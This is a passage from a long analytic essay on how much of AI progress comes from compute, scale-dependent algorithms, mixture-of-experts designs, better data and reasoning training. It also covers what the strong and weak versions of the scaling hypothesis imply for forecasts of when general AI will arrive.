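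The modern and Retro Transformers gave nearly parallel lines, so several years of refinements had barely changed the exponent. The choice of optimiser made about the same difference at every scale tested. The LSTM's line was clearly shallower than the Transformer's. In the first version, the LSTM needed 6.28 times as much compute to reach a loss of 5.3, but 26 times as much to reach 4.4. Extrapolating the fitted lines gives a gap of about 91× at the compute of leading models in 2017, when the Transformer appeared. At 1.3 × 10^22 operations, which the researchers took as the frontier in 2023, the gap is 725×, even for a Transformer trained in the proportions that Kaplan and colleagues had recommended.

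The other scale-dependent change was the switch from those proportions to the ones Hoffmann and colleagues found, which use more text for each parameter. Gundlach and colleagues calculated its effect from the published scaling laws instead of training models. The old rule does little harm near the sizes where Kaplan's team tested it, but the harm grows as budgets increase beyond that range. The first version of their paper estimated the gain from switching at 3.7× for the 2023 frontier and nearly 10× at 2 × 10^23 operations, its compute figure for 2025.

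In the current version, the gains extrapolated to frontier scale come to 3,360×. The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of that gain, calculated in logarithms because the factors multiply. Those two changes contribute roughly 1,270×, and everything else contributes 2.65×.

MIT FutureTech, the laboratory that produced the paper, put the share at 91% when it announced the first version. That figure is for 2025 compute levels, at which the first version's total was 21,400×. The abstract that Gundlach and colleagues presented at ICML in 2026 gives a total of 6,930× by 2023 and a share close to 90%. The revision halved the total but hardly changed the share.

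The share of progress that comes from the two scale-dependent changes depends on what the total includes. Gundlach and colleagues leave out better training data and better tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens, because they could not test either properly. In the first version of their paper, they estimated these gains at about 3× and 1.6×. If both gains are real and scale-independent, including them raises the total to about 16,000×, not far from Ho's estimate, and lowers the share to 74%.

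Much of this gain depended on growth in training compute. Using the first version's fits, Forethought calculates that the 21,400× gain at frontier scale would have been 155× if training runs had stayed at 10^18 operations. A passage in the paper's first version gives a lower figure of 20× for that scale.

### One history, two rates of progress

When gains depend on scale, the measured speed of algorithmic progress depends on which old algorithm is the baseline. For example, a laboratory might train the same improved Transformer three years in a row, using ten times more compute each year but inventing nothing new. This Transformer is twice as efficient as a plain one at any scale, but its efficiency gain over an old recurrent network grows 2.5-fold with each tenfold increase in compute.

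| Year | Training compute | Gain over the recurrent network | Gain over the plain Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^20 | 40× | 2× |
| 2 | 10^21 | 100× | 2× |
| 3 | 10^22 | 250× | 2× |

An analyst who uses the recurrent network as the baseline will correctly report that algorithms become 2.5 times better every year, while one who uses the plain Transformer will correctly report no progress after the first year. If the budget had stayed at 10^20, the third column would be 40× in every row.

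Gundlach and colleagues ran the same exercise with their own estimates. In the first version, a series of Transformers that differ only in size improves by 63% a year relative to LSTMs and not at all relative to an ordinary Transformer. They stress that this differs from the familiar warning that progress may stop, because measured gains over a fixed old algorithm could continue exponentially forever while nobody improved on the current one. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* now allows that much of the measured efficiency gain may come from scaling up a few scale-dependent changes. It also suggests that most software progress may come from better data, which these experiments did not vary.

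### How far the result can be stretched

The largest Transformer in these experiments used about 2 × 10^17 operations, by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token. The 2023 frontier is about 65,000 times larger. When extrapolating the gain that far, an error of 0.05 in its exponent changes the answer by a factor of 1.7, so it isn't surprising that a revision could halve the total.

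Tuning is a second weak point. The Transformer's measured exponent of 0.094 agrees with an independent study that used the same tokenizer, but there is little to compare the LSTM's exponent with, because hardly anyone has published on how to scale LSTMs. Turning off dropout, a standard safeguard against memorising, lowered one LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9. Other untried settings might close more of the gap or change the LSTM's exponent. Gundlach and colleagues also used a plain one-layer LSTM and left out the variants invented since 2018. Other estimates of the gain from switching to Transformers are somewhat lower than their 91×. Ho's team had put it at 60×, and Sanderson and colleagues at 20–50× for about 10^19 operations. These estimates are still several times larger than the gain Gundlach's team measured in its smallest models.

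Published gains need even more caution, because inventors tend to compare a new method with a poorly tuned old one. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) gives the example of Muon, a newer optimiser whose first reported speedup over AdamW was 1.3×. A later report gave 2×, but its AdamW baseline used a notably low learning rate.

All these results measure pretraining loss, so they aren't direct evidence about post-training, which has produced some of the largest recent gains in ability. Forethought thinks it likely that reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers is scale-dependent too. A model has to solve a problem occasionally before training can reinforce what worked, and small models level off at much lower performance than large ones. But Forethought calls the question deeply uncertain, and nobody has measured how the gain varies with compute.

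### Mixture-of-experts

The largest gain that Gundlach and colleagues treated as scale-independent, from mixture-of-experts models, now looks scale-dependent. An ordinary, or dense, Transformer uses every parameter to process every token. A mixture-of-experts model replaces some layers with many smaller networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them, so the model can hold many more parameters without doing more calculation per token. Gundlach and colleagues trained no such models and took a gain of at most 2× from earlier papers. In the current version of their paper, they acknowledge that newer designs may be scale-dependent but place them outside the period it covers.

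In 2022, by contrast, Aidan Clark and colleagues found that mixture-of-experts models lose their advantage over dense models above a certain size. Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*, traced this result to Clark's team training every model on 130 billion tokens, which was too little text for the bigger ones. Krajewski and colleagues varied both the amount of text and the size of the experts in over 100 runs, with models of up to 3.7 billion parameters, and found that the advantage grew with scale. By their fit, a dense model needs 20 times the compute to match a mixture-of-experts model trained with 10^20 operations, and over 40 times the compute to match one trained with more than 10^25.

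*Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues, 2025) fits over 280 runs with a single formula that allows for both findings. When the amount of text is fixed, larger models benefit less from experts. When text and model size both grow as the budget allows, the savings from experts increase. The benefit of an improvement can therefore appear to grow or shrink with scale, depending on what the experimenter allows to grow.

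Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), at the Chinese company Ant Group, ran the best test so far in *Towards Greater Leverage*. They trained over 300 models and measured the compute a dense model needs divided by the compute a mixture-of-experts model needs to reach the same loss, which is the compute-equivalent gain under another name. The gain rose as a smaller fraction of the experts worked on each token and, for a given design, as the compute budget grew. From runs of up to 3 × 10^20 operations, they predicted a gain of over 7× at 10^22. They then trained a mixture-of-experts model with 17.5 billion parameters, 0.85 billion of them active for each token, and a dense model with 6.1 billion, both on the same trillion tokens. The mixture-of-experts model matched the dense one with less than a seventh of the compute. This confirms a prediction well outside the fitted range, but at only one large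 scale.

The size of the gain is unsettled, since 20× at 10^20 and 7× at 10^22 can't both describe the same design. In a LessWrong discussion of Gundlach's paper, titled *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, one commenter explained why many published figures are low. In an experiment the commenter cites, activating one expert in 8 triples efficiency and activating one in 32 multiplies it by 6, but only if the model also gets 3 or 6 times more text per active parameter, respectively, than a dense one. Studies that give both models the same amount of text per active parameter miss most of the gain. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) gives theoretical conditions under which extra experts mainly change the constant in the scaling law, not the exponent, which would make the gain the same at every scale. The experiments on balance suggest that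 the gain grows with scale. Even at only 2×, moving mixture-of-experts into the scale-dependent group would raise that group's share of Gundlach's total from 88% to about 96%.

### Dividing the credit between scale and ideas

Suppose researchers move from an old algorithm at 10^18 operations to a new one at 10^22, and the new algorithm is worth 50× at the smaller budget and 1,000× at the larger. Measured in terms of the old algorithm, effective compute grows ten-million-fold. If they switched algorithms first and then scaled up, the new algorithm contributed 50× and scale 200,000×. If they scaled up first, scale contributed 10,000× and the new algorithm 1,000×. On a log scale, the new algorithm accounts for 24% of the gain in the first case and 43% in the second. The difference, a factor of 20, comes from combining the new algorithm with the larger budget, and there is no correct way to divide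 it between them.

Calculations of effective compute, including the yearly breakdown by Genewein and colleagues, assume that an algorithmic improvement multiplies effective compute by the same factor at every scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) calls such models misspecified, because past algorithmic progress has largely favoured large scales. As an extreme alternative, it describes a world in which better algorithms raise capability only while there is enough training compute to make use of them, so a sudden large improvement in algorithms would achieve little until training compute increased.

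Scale-dependence also bears on Branwen's guess that recurrent networks would probably have done as well as Transformers. The fits in the paper's first version imply that the two big changes together reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 8,500 at 2 × 10^23 operations, somewhat less than GPT-3's training run. An LSTM would have needed about 1.7 × 10^27 operations to reach the same loss, about 17 times the roughly 10^26 that Forethought gives for the largest runs today. The current version's lower total would reduce this figure, perhaps by half. Using a Transformer saves only some money in an experiment at 10^15 operations, but at GPT-3's scale nobody could have afforded to do without it. The test that separates the strong and weak versions of the hypothesis is whether more compute could have replaced an idea, and the answer depends on the scale.

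Both versions therefore need restating in terms of slopes. The strong version becomes the claim that present methods improve steeply enough with compute, in both loss and abilities, to reach general intelligence at an affordable price, so that further ideas would only make it arrive sooner. The weak version becomes the claim that the present slope is too shallow, or leads to something other than general intelligence, and that somebody must still find a method with a better one. Supporters of the strong version can point out that Transformers have needed few changes of slope since 2017, and that one of those was only a better rule for allocating compute. Supporters of the weak version can answer that the Transformer was exactly the kind of idea they mean, and that scaling LSTMs would also have looked like a law of nature until it became unaffordable.

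Restated this way, the weak version no longer treats discovery as independent of scale. A method that improves faster with scale may show little advantage over the old one in a small experiment, or even do worse, so researchers without large budgets could discard it. Larger budgets make such a method easier to recognise as well as more valuable. People have drawn opposite conclusions from this about whether AI could speed up its own development on a fixed stock of hardware. History is little help in settling the question, because there have been only two clear changes of this kind, or three counting mixture-of-experts, which is too few to estimate how long the next one will take.

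## What released models show about compute, algorithms and data

Nobody can afford to train a frontier model several times just to compare methods, so controlled experiments stop far below the largest scales. Analysts who want evidence at full scale have to use the models that companies happened to release. They use each model's release date, score and estimated training compute to work out how much of the improvement over time the extra compute explains, and call the rest algorithmic progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* points out that economists measure productivity the same way, as the growth that extra inputs don't explain. The remainder includes the effects of everything the analysts did not measure, including better training data.

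### Fitting a curve to many models

The estimate that Gundlach's team set out to explain came from this kind of work. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, gathered 231 models from 2012 to 2023 for which they knew the number of parameters, the amount of training text and the loss on standard passages from Wikipedia and from the Penn Treebank, an older collection of text. They took the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues and let each parameter and each token count for more as the years passed:

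L = E + A/(N · e^(α′t))^α + B/(D · e^(β′t))^β

Here t is the number of years since a reference date, and α′ and β′ are the yearly rates at which researchers learned to get more out of parameters and data. If both were zero, a 2023 model would do no better than a 2012 model of the same size trained on the same amount of text. Compute is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so the compute needed to reach a given loss falls at a rate equal to the sum of the two rates.

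That compute halved every 8.4 months in their preferred fit, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This is a 2.7-fold fall per year, with a range of 1.8-fold to 6.4-fold. Over 2014 to 2023, it compounds to the well-known 22,000-fold reduction. Training compute grew about a million-fold in the same years, so it accounted for a little under two-thirds of the growth in effective compute on a log scale. Another method, which averages what each factor adds to the predicted improvement, attributed 60–95% of the improvement to compute and 5–40% to algorithms.

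Ho and colleagues acknowledged that no two models in the data differ in efficiency by 10,000×, let alone 22,000×, and warned that some improvements might do little at small scale. Their main formula cannot represent improvements that help more at larger scales. It gives the Transformer an almost constant advantage of 7.2× (3.3× to 45.7×), whereas Gundlach and colleagues later extrapolated an advantage that grows into the hundreds. Variants of the formula in which the exponents changed over time fitted the data about equally well.

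Loss on old Wikipedia passages also says little about what people now want from a model, and most benchmarks last only a year or two before the best models get nearly everything right. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with this by putting 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale. They estimated a capability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark, such that a model scores 50% when the two are equal. Then they related capability to training compute F:

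C = k · ln F + b

The slope k measures how much capability increases with extra compute, and b represents the quality of the algorithms and data. Estimating k required models that differed in compute and little else. Only three families qualified, all of them Meta's Llama models, with four models in each. The average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among the leading models. The compute needed to reach a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. This estimate depends heavily on the choice of family: Llama 2 alone gives 4× and Llama 3.1 alone gives 20×. Nobody knows why Llama 3.1 is so different.

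### Tracking the least compute that reaches a score

Another method measures progress without a formula relating compute to ability. The analyst picks a score, finds the first model that reached it, and then lists every later model that reached it with less compute than any before. The slope of a line through these models is the rate of progress.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025) estimates how fast the compute needed to reach a given score fell for models from 2023 to 2025, using an index that averages ten benchmarks. The median rate across score levels was 16× a year. An average that gave more weight to the levels with better data was 57×, the source of the title's figure. Scher's overall judgement was 20×, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×. Ho and colleagues had tried the same method in an appendix and got a median of 10×, with results from 2×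 to 400×. They trusted it less than their fitted curve. Scher replied that a curve whose slope depends on 12 Llama models is hardly more reliable.

Some of the lines imply absurd rates, including a gain of 30,000× a year at one score level in Scher's data. That line begins with Grok 3, which xAI trained with an enormous amount of compute. About a week later, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level with an estimated tenth as much, a difference that did not come from a discovery made that week. When a critic objected that a couple of wasteful models were driving the result, Scher reran the analysis without Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1. The weighted average fell to 44× and the median did not change. For the following year, the critic forecast a 13-fold fall in compute and Scher a 20-fold fall, so they disagreed less about the rate than about how far to trust the method.

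| Estimate | Measure of ability | Yearly fall in compute needed | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Loss on fixed texts | 2.7× | 1.8–6.4× (95% interval) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, fitted curve | 38 benchmarks | 6× | 1–50× (across Llama families) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, least compute | 38 benchmarks | 10× | 2–400× (lowest and highest) |
| Scher, 2025, overall judgement | Ten benchmarks | 20× | 2–200× (80% interval) |

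Scher stresses that the higher figures measure catching up with the leader. A company that follows the leader already knows that the result is possible, and it can train on the leader's outputs (distillation). An early distilled model, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the performance of its teacher, the original model, with 3% of the training compute. That 3% excludes the compute used to train the teacher. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B also saved training compute, beating a Qwen model released 7.5 months earlier with about a tenth as much, but it is more expensive to run because it reasons at such length before answering. When followers catch up fast, abilities spread quickly once one developer has them. The strong and weak versions of the hypothesis differ on what happens at the frontier, where there is no teacher to copy.

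### An error of unknown direction

Some developers have better methods than others in the same year, but the 2024 estimate assumes that their methods are equally good. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) estimates that the compute needed for the same capability differs by up to 61× between developers, while progress shared by all of them reduced it by only 7.5×. Training compute at the frontier grew nearly 5,000-fold in the same data, and the paper concludes that compute drives progress at the frontier while better methods mostly make smaller models cheaper.

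*Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) shows how differences in the quality of laboratories' methods can bias estimates of algorithmic progress. Laboratories decide how much to spend on a model after testing their methods in small experiments. If those with the best methods use less data, their models do well with little text for a reason the analyst cannot observe. The fit then underestimates the effect of data and attributes to the passage of time improvement that came from more data, so progress looks too fast. If the best laboratories instead use the most data, progress looks too slow.

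Ho and colleagues may have overestimated the rate of algorithmic progress. Their fit gave an exponent for data of about 0.04, but controlled experiments give about 0.37. The rate is calculated by dividing by this exponent, so their estimate could be nine times too high, which would turn a 2.7-fold yearly gain into one of about 12%. Whitfill presents this only as a first pass, because the two exponents could differ for other reasons. Ho and colleagues attribute the difference to the scale of the models in their data. In Whitfill's simulations, a true rate of 45% a year was estimated as 93% when better methods were paired with less data, and as 16.5% when they were paired with more.

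Anson Ho, the first author of both the 2024 and the 2025 estimates, has called the criticism potentially devastating. Writing for Epoch AI in February 2026, Ho still guessed that software progress, including post-training, runs at about 10× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×, partly because several approaches all point to fast progress. That agreement is some evidence, but it is weakened because the approaches share many models and unmeasured variables. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a more cautious 2–6× a year for algorithms, and 5× for training compute. On those figures, algorithms supply 30% to 53% of the yearly growth in effective compute, which is too wide a range to say whether algorithms or compute matters more.

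### Better data under the name of better algorithms

The released models make a tenfold efficiency gain every year hard to believe. GPT-2 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at that rate DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times more efficient. The two designs do not differ nearly enough to explain that. Scale-dependent gains, of the kind Gundlach and colleagues measured, could explain part of the gain. Data explains the rest, and Ho thinks it is probably the larger part.

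Ho credits the best argument for the role of better data to the researcher Beren Millidge. Developers used to train on web pages more or less as they found them. Now they filter the pages heavily, have other models write new material, and pay experts for worked examples in subjects where they want the model to improve. Surge AI, one seller of such data, had revenue of over $1 billion by August 2025. Ho adds that models kept improving in a year when training compute grew little. Better data can explain that improvement, but scale-dependent algorithms cannot, because they bring gains only as compute rises.

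Better data is a good explanation for the fast rates that analysts find with benchmarks, but a weaker one for the 8.4-month halving time, which rests on loss. Training on thousands of worked algebra problems will raise a model's score on a mathematics benchmark but will hardly help it predict old Wikipedia articles. Such training also raises the suspicion that models have merely learned the tests. Ho and colleagues looked for this by comparing benchmarks whose results developers advertise with benchmarks they ignore. Models came out 0.12 units more capable on the advertised ones, compared with the 0.55 units by which the frontier rises each year, and the difference was not statistically significant. So the improvement seems to extend beyond the advertised tests, at least to other benchmarks.

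In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes (2026) divided the remainder into five parts. The first is the core learning algorithm. Byrnes thinks that, apart from the Transformer and the correction by Hoffmann and colleagues, everything since 2018 adds up to less than 10×, or about 30% a year. The second is methods for handling very long inputs, which Byrnes considers important but cannot quantify. The third is engineering for particular hardware, which takes a lot of labour and has a ceiling because nobody can use more than 100% of a chip. The fourth is data. The fifth is changes that do not look like efficiency gains, such as reinforcement learning, images and tool use.

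It is easy to count hardware engineering twice, once as algorithmic progress and once as growth in compute. Suppose a company uses its chips at 60% of their rated speed, then buys many more, and the added traffic between chips lowers that figure to 40%. Its engineers then restore it to 60%. The company may well record a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain, while an outside analyst records the new chips as growth in compute. Byrnes suspects that this accounts for part of Dario Amodei's 2025 estimate that algorithms improve about fourfold a year. Figures collected by a commenter are consistent with this, since large training runs from 2019 to 2025 used between 30% and 55% of their chips' capacity, with no steady rise.

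Byrnes checked this against a real case, GPT-2, which OpenAI spent about $43,000 on computing to train in 2019. Seven years later, Andrej Karpathy's nanochat matched it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73, roughly 600 times less. Byrnes suggests the saving might break down as follows (the yearly figures spread each factor evenly over seven years).

| Part of the saving | Factor | Per year |
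|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6× | 1.29× |
| Better learning algorithm | 5× | 1.26× |
| Engineering for the hardware | 2.5× | 1.14× |
| Better data | 8× | 1.35× |
| Together | 600× | 2.49× |

Only the total was measured. The hardware factor comes from a general trend in prices, and Byrnes guessed the other three so that the product would match the total. The table therefore shows that the breakdown is possible, not that it is correct. The guess about data is reasonable, because OpenAI trained GPT-2 on pages that Reddit users had linked to, while Karpathy used educational text, which suits a test of knowledge. A $73 model is too small to gain much from scale-dependent algorithms, so the shares at the frontier could be quite different.

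One commenter objected that the contributions of compute, algorithms and data cannot be separated. Better algorithms make synthetic data possible, and practice problems for reinforcement learning would be useless if nobody had made reinforcement learning work. The objection is right, and it makes the credit hard to divide precisely. It matters less for choosing between the two versions of the scaling hypothesis, where the difficulty is that data fits neither version neatly. Branwen's strong version expected sophisticated behaviour to emerge from training on a huge variety of text. If a model is good at medicine because doctors wrote thousands of examples for it, that expectation has partly failed, since people had to add the ability deliberately. But a company can buy doctors' time, as it buys chips, without waiting for a discovery. The weak version as defined here includes new data methods,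 so the evidence on data favours it, though companies can largely meet the need for data by spending money.

### Reasoning models as a disputed test

Late in 2024, several news outlets reported that OpenAI and its rivals were getting smaller gains from larger pretraining runs than they had hoped. This looked like the levelling-off that the weak version predicts. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that OpenAI had trouble with pretraining, built its flagship models on the same base model, GPT-4o, for 18 months, and has since fixed the problem. If so, at least part of the slowdown was due to OpenAI's execution rather than a limit of the method.

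Ilya Sutskever, whom Branwen had named as one of the two main believers in the strong version, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025 that an age of scaling had begun in 2020, after eight years in which research led the field, and that research would take the lead again from 2026. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) notes that the dates are his own and approximate. He has a stake in this view, because his company, Safe Superintelligence, has raised $3 billion and would benefit if ideas counted for more than the largest budgets. His change of emphasis is still striking, because he did so much to bring about the age of scaling.

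OpenAI released o1, the first of the reasoning models, in September 2024. These models go through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers and write out long chains of thought before they reply. In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, Anson Ho and Arden Berg fitted a curve relating pretraining compute to benchmark scores for OpenAI's ordinary models, then used it to estimate how much compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. On a test of graduate-level science questions, it would have needed about 9 times as much. Estimates from other benchmarks and a pair of Claude models ranged from 1× to 100×, centred on roughly 10×. The reasoning training itself probably added less than 20% to the compute.

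People who consider this the new idea that the weak version requires can cite that last figure. The improvement came from a change of method that cost very little, and Ho and Berg call it a major algorithmic innovation, perhaps worth more than the Transformer on these benchmarks. It also came just as pretraining seemed to be faltering.

Others see this as more scaling. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Amodei treated rewards as one more objective of the kind his 2017 list had allowed for. Much of the progress after o1 did come from scaling the same method. SemiAnalysis attributes OpenAI's gains over those 18 months to post-training and increasing amounts of reinforcement learning. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, a running collection of its research, GPT-5 used less total training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI focused on post-training a smaller model. Even the initial gain was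 partly due to scale, since about half of it in the Claude models came from letting the model think for longer, which multiplied the text it produced by 10 to 20.

Whether more compute could have replaced reasoning training depends on how far that training had gone. A rich company could have trained a GPT-4o ten times larger, so o1 by itself is compatible with the strong version. On the capability scale of Ho and colleagues, GPT-4o scores 1.77 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. With their average value of k, closing that gap by pretraining alone would take roughly 190 times GPT-4o's compute. The values from the separate Llama families give estimates from 80 to 1,500 times. There is also too little text for a pretraining run many orders of magnitude larger than today's. OpenAI spent more compute on GPT-4.5 than on GPT-5, but GPT-4.5 scored only 2.09, below o1's 2.28.

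This is a long extrapolation from a few Llama models, and GPT-5 also had better data than GPT-4o. If the extrapolation is right, text prediction alone would have become too expensive somewhere between o1 and GPT-5, and the strong version is false of text prediction. The strong version could still be true of text prediction and reinforcement learning together. Its supporters can argue that the scalable method is now complete, though supporters of the weak version can reply that people said the same in 2020.

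### Did progress speed up?

If reasoning training had only continued the old trend, progress over time should look like a straight line. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight possible curves, from a straight line to one that shoots up to infinity, by fitting each to earlier data and checking its predictions for the next six months. Three of four measures showed clear acceleration since 2023: Epoch's general capability index, a mathematics index, and the length of software tasks that models can complete, measured by the research organisation METR. The curve that did best across the three consisted of two straight lines, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models. The line for reasoning models started with a jump and then rose two to three times as steeply.

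The exception was WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems on which a model gets five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. A single straight line fitted its results best. This may be because developers have not aimed their reinforcement learning at such conditions, but the data also covered only about a year before the reasoning models, so a change of pace could have been missed. The three measures that accelerated focus heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. In earlier work, Ho and Berg had found almost no benefit from reasoning on about a tenth of the benchmarks they examined, including one for creative writing and one for identifying where a photograph was taken.

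Ho and colleagues had found a similar break with their own scale. Progress at the frontier sped up by a factor of 1.95, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year, but the break fell in April 2024, some months before o1. Their method also detected an acceleration in 38% of simulated histories that contained none, so the exact date deserves little weight.

Faster progress over time would show that reinforcement learning changed the slope in the way the Transformer did only if the return on compute had also become steeper. Companies began with very small amounts of reasoning training and could multiply them much faster than they could multiply whole training runs. While they can do this, progress speeds up even if each tenfold increase in compute produces no more improvement than before. The speedup has to end when reasoning training takes up a large part of the compute budget. *Compute scaling drives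 reasoning model gains but cannot last forever*, published by The Decoder, reported on this limit in connection with an earlier Epoch analysis. The acceleration is good evidence that the method changed and that the change mattered, but poor evidence about how much further the new method will go.

### The strongest systems of late 2026

In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on Epoch AI's general index, followed by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 with 164. GPT-5 has about 150. Astra led in mathematics but trailed Fable 5.1 in software engineering, 164 to 167. The two companies had access to similar amounts of compute but produced models with different strengths, which suggests that choices about data and training still matter at the largest scale.

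In the autumn, AI systems from the same two companies proved some of the most famous open conjectures in mathematics. In October, Scott Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* (2026), OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely computers can approximate the answers to hard problems. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude and written in the proof-checking language Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). These proofs show that networks trained on text and rewards can do original research in mathematics. That counts against the more confident forms of the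 new-paradigm view, and against any weak version of the scaling hypothesis which held that present methods could not reach this level.

Released models' results in mathematics do not show whether the strong or weak version is right, because these models had more compute, more reinforcement learning, better data and longer thinking than their predecessors, all at the same time. Outsiders cannot separate the effects of these changes while developers publish so little about post-training compute. Mathematics is also where reinforcement learning should work best, since a computer can check a formal proof and reward exactly the steps that succeeded. The strong version implies that the same recipe, at a large enough scale, will also work for tasks that are harder to check, such as running a company or choosing a research programme, whereas the weak version implies that these tasks will require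 a further idea. To test this, a laboratory would have to train models of several sizes with the same complete recipe, including reinforcement learning, and measure their results on such tasks.

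## What each version implies for timelines

Forecasters usually turn growth rates into dates with effective compute, the product of training compute and efficiency. If compute grows by a factor g each year and efficiency by a factor h, then effective compute grows by (g · h)^T in T years. Let R be the total increase that general AI requires. Setting the two equal and taking logarithms gives

T = log R / (log g + log h)

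Nobody knows R, but suppose for illustration that it is 10,000. Compute has recently grown about 4.1× a year, and a mid-range estimate for efficiency growth is 3× a year.

| Yearly growth in compute | Yearly growth in efficiency | Years to a 10,000-fold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1× | 3× | 3.7 |
| 4.1× | none | 6.5 |
| none | 3× | 8.4 |
| none | 1.9× (doubling every 13 months) | about 14 |

The 13-month doubling in the last row comes from commercial optimisation software. Between 1996 and 2017, these programs halved their solving time for a standard set of problems about every 13 months on fixed hardware.

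The rate at which algorithms become more efficient is very uncertain, with Epoch AI's collected estimates ranging from about 1.1× to 300× a year once their margins of error are included. If compute keeps growing at 4.1× a year, a 10,000-fold increase in effective compute would take between 1.3 and 6.1 years across that range. If compute stopped growing, it would take between 1.6 and 97 years. Forecasters can therefore disagree widely about algorithmic progress and still give similar dates, as long as they all expect compute to keep growing.

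The two rows with frozen compute also assume that efficiency would improve just as fast without more compute. If much of the past gain came from scale-dependent improvements, as Gundlach and colleagues found, efficiency would improve more slowly and 8.4 years is too short. AI systems that speed up AI research would shorten the time.

### Waiting for scale, and waiting for an idea

Under the strong version, R and the growth rates determine the date. The growth rates depend on investment, chip production and electricity, which outsiders can partly observe, so a believer can revise the forecast when a company doubles its budget or cancels a data centre. In its report *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI extrapolated the growth of compute, power and data to the end of the decade and judged that developers could probably overcome each bottleneck. If the strong version is true and R is 10,000, that growth would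 put the date within the decade.

Under the weak version, general AI needs both enough scale and the missing idea, so it arrives when the later of the two does. The formula gives only the date for scale. Suppose scale will be sufficient in 3.7 years. If somebody finds the idea in two years, general AI arrives in 3.7 years, the same as under the strong version. If finding the idea takes eight years, general AI arrives in eight years, however many chips companies buy.

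A new idea can also bring the date forward if it offers a second route to general AI instead of a missing piece of the first. Suppose there is a 60% chance that scale will be sufficient by some year, and an independent 50% chance that somebody will have found the idea by then. The chance of general AI by that year is 60% if scale alone is enough, 30% if both are necessary, and 80% if either is enough. The possibility of a new paradigm is therefore a reason to expect longer timelines only for someone who thinks the present one will fail.

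The strong version doesn't always imply an earlier date. Someone who thinks present methods will work, but only with a hundred billion times more effective compute, expects to wait about ten years at present growth rates. Someone who thinks present methods lack one idea that researchers are close to finding may expect to wait three years.

### When compute growth slows

Since nobody knows R, a forecaster might spread the probability evenly, with a 10% chance that the threshold lies within each of the next ten factors of ten. As seen from today, the chance of arrival in a given year is then 10% for each factor of ten by which effective compute grows that year. If compute grows 4.1× a year and efficiency 3×, effective compute grows about 12×, slightly more than one factor of ten, so the chance is about 11%. If spending stops rising and compute grows only because chips improve, by perhaps 1.5×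 a year, the chance drops to 6.5%. If efficiency gains also slow in proportion, it drops to 3%.

Efficiency might slow in this way because researchers test new algorithms by running experiments, which also use compute. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out what follows if experiments are the only bottleneck. They used a standard economic model of research:

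growth rate of efficiency = (λ/β) × growth rate of experimental compute

Here λ measures how much extra experiments speed up research, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Task length and compute both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025, and from this they derived that the length of task a model can complete is a power of effective compute. If that relationship holds, the growth rate of task length is proportional to that of compute, so halving compute growth also halves task-length growth. In the 10,000-fold illustration, halving the growth rate of compute alone delays the threshold from 3.7 years to 5.1, and halving both rates delays it to 7.3.

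Whitfill and colleagues estimated how slower compute growth would affect METR's time horizon, the length of software task that AI completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. The time horizon doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2025. They used OpenAI's projection of its spending up to 2030, in which compute growth slows from about 2028, and assumed that growth would continue at the 2029–2030 rate after that. The slowdown would delay the point at which AI completes month-long tasks half the time from 2029, on the old trend, to 2033. For 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the wait falls in the slow period.

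Whitfill and colleagues checked one part of the argument on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, task length rose with training compute in roughly a straight line on logarithmic axes, and the slopes were similar. The line levelled off somewhat at the top, and they don't consider two families decisive. The historical record can't establish that compute was the cause, because the number of researchers was growing over the same years. If companies keep hiring while compute growth slows, or if AI does the research, the delay will be shorter. Their model excludes a software intelligence explosion by assumption.

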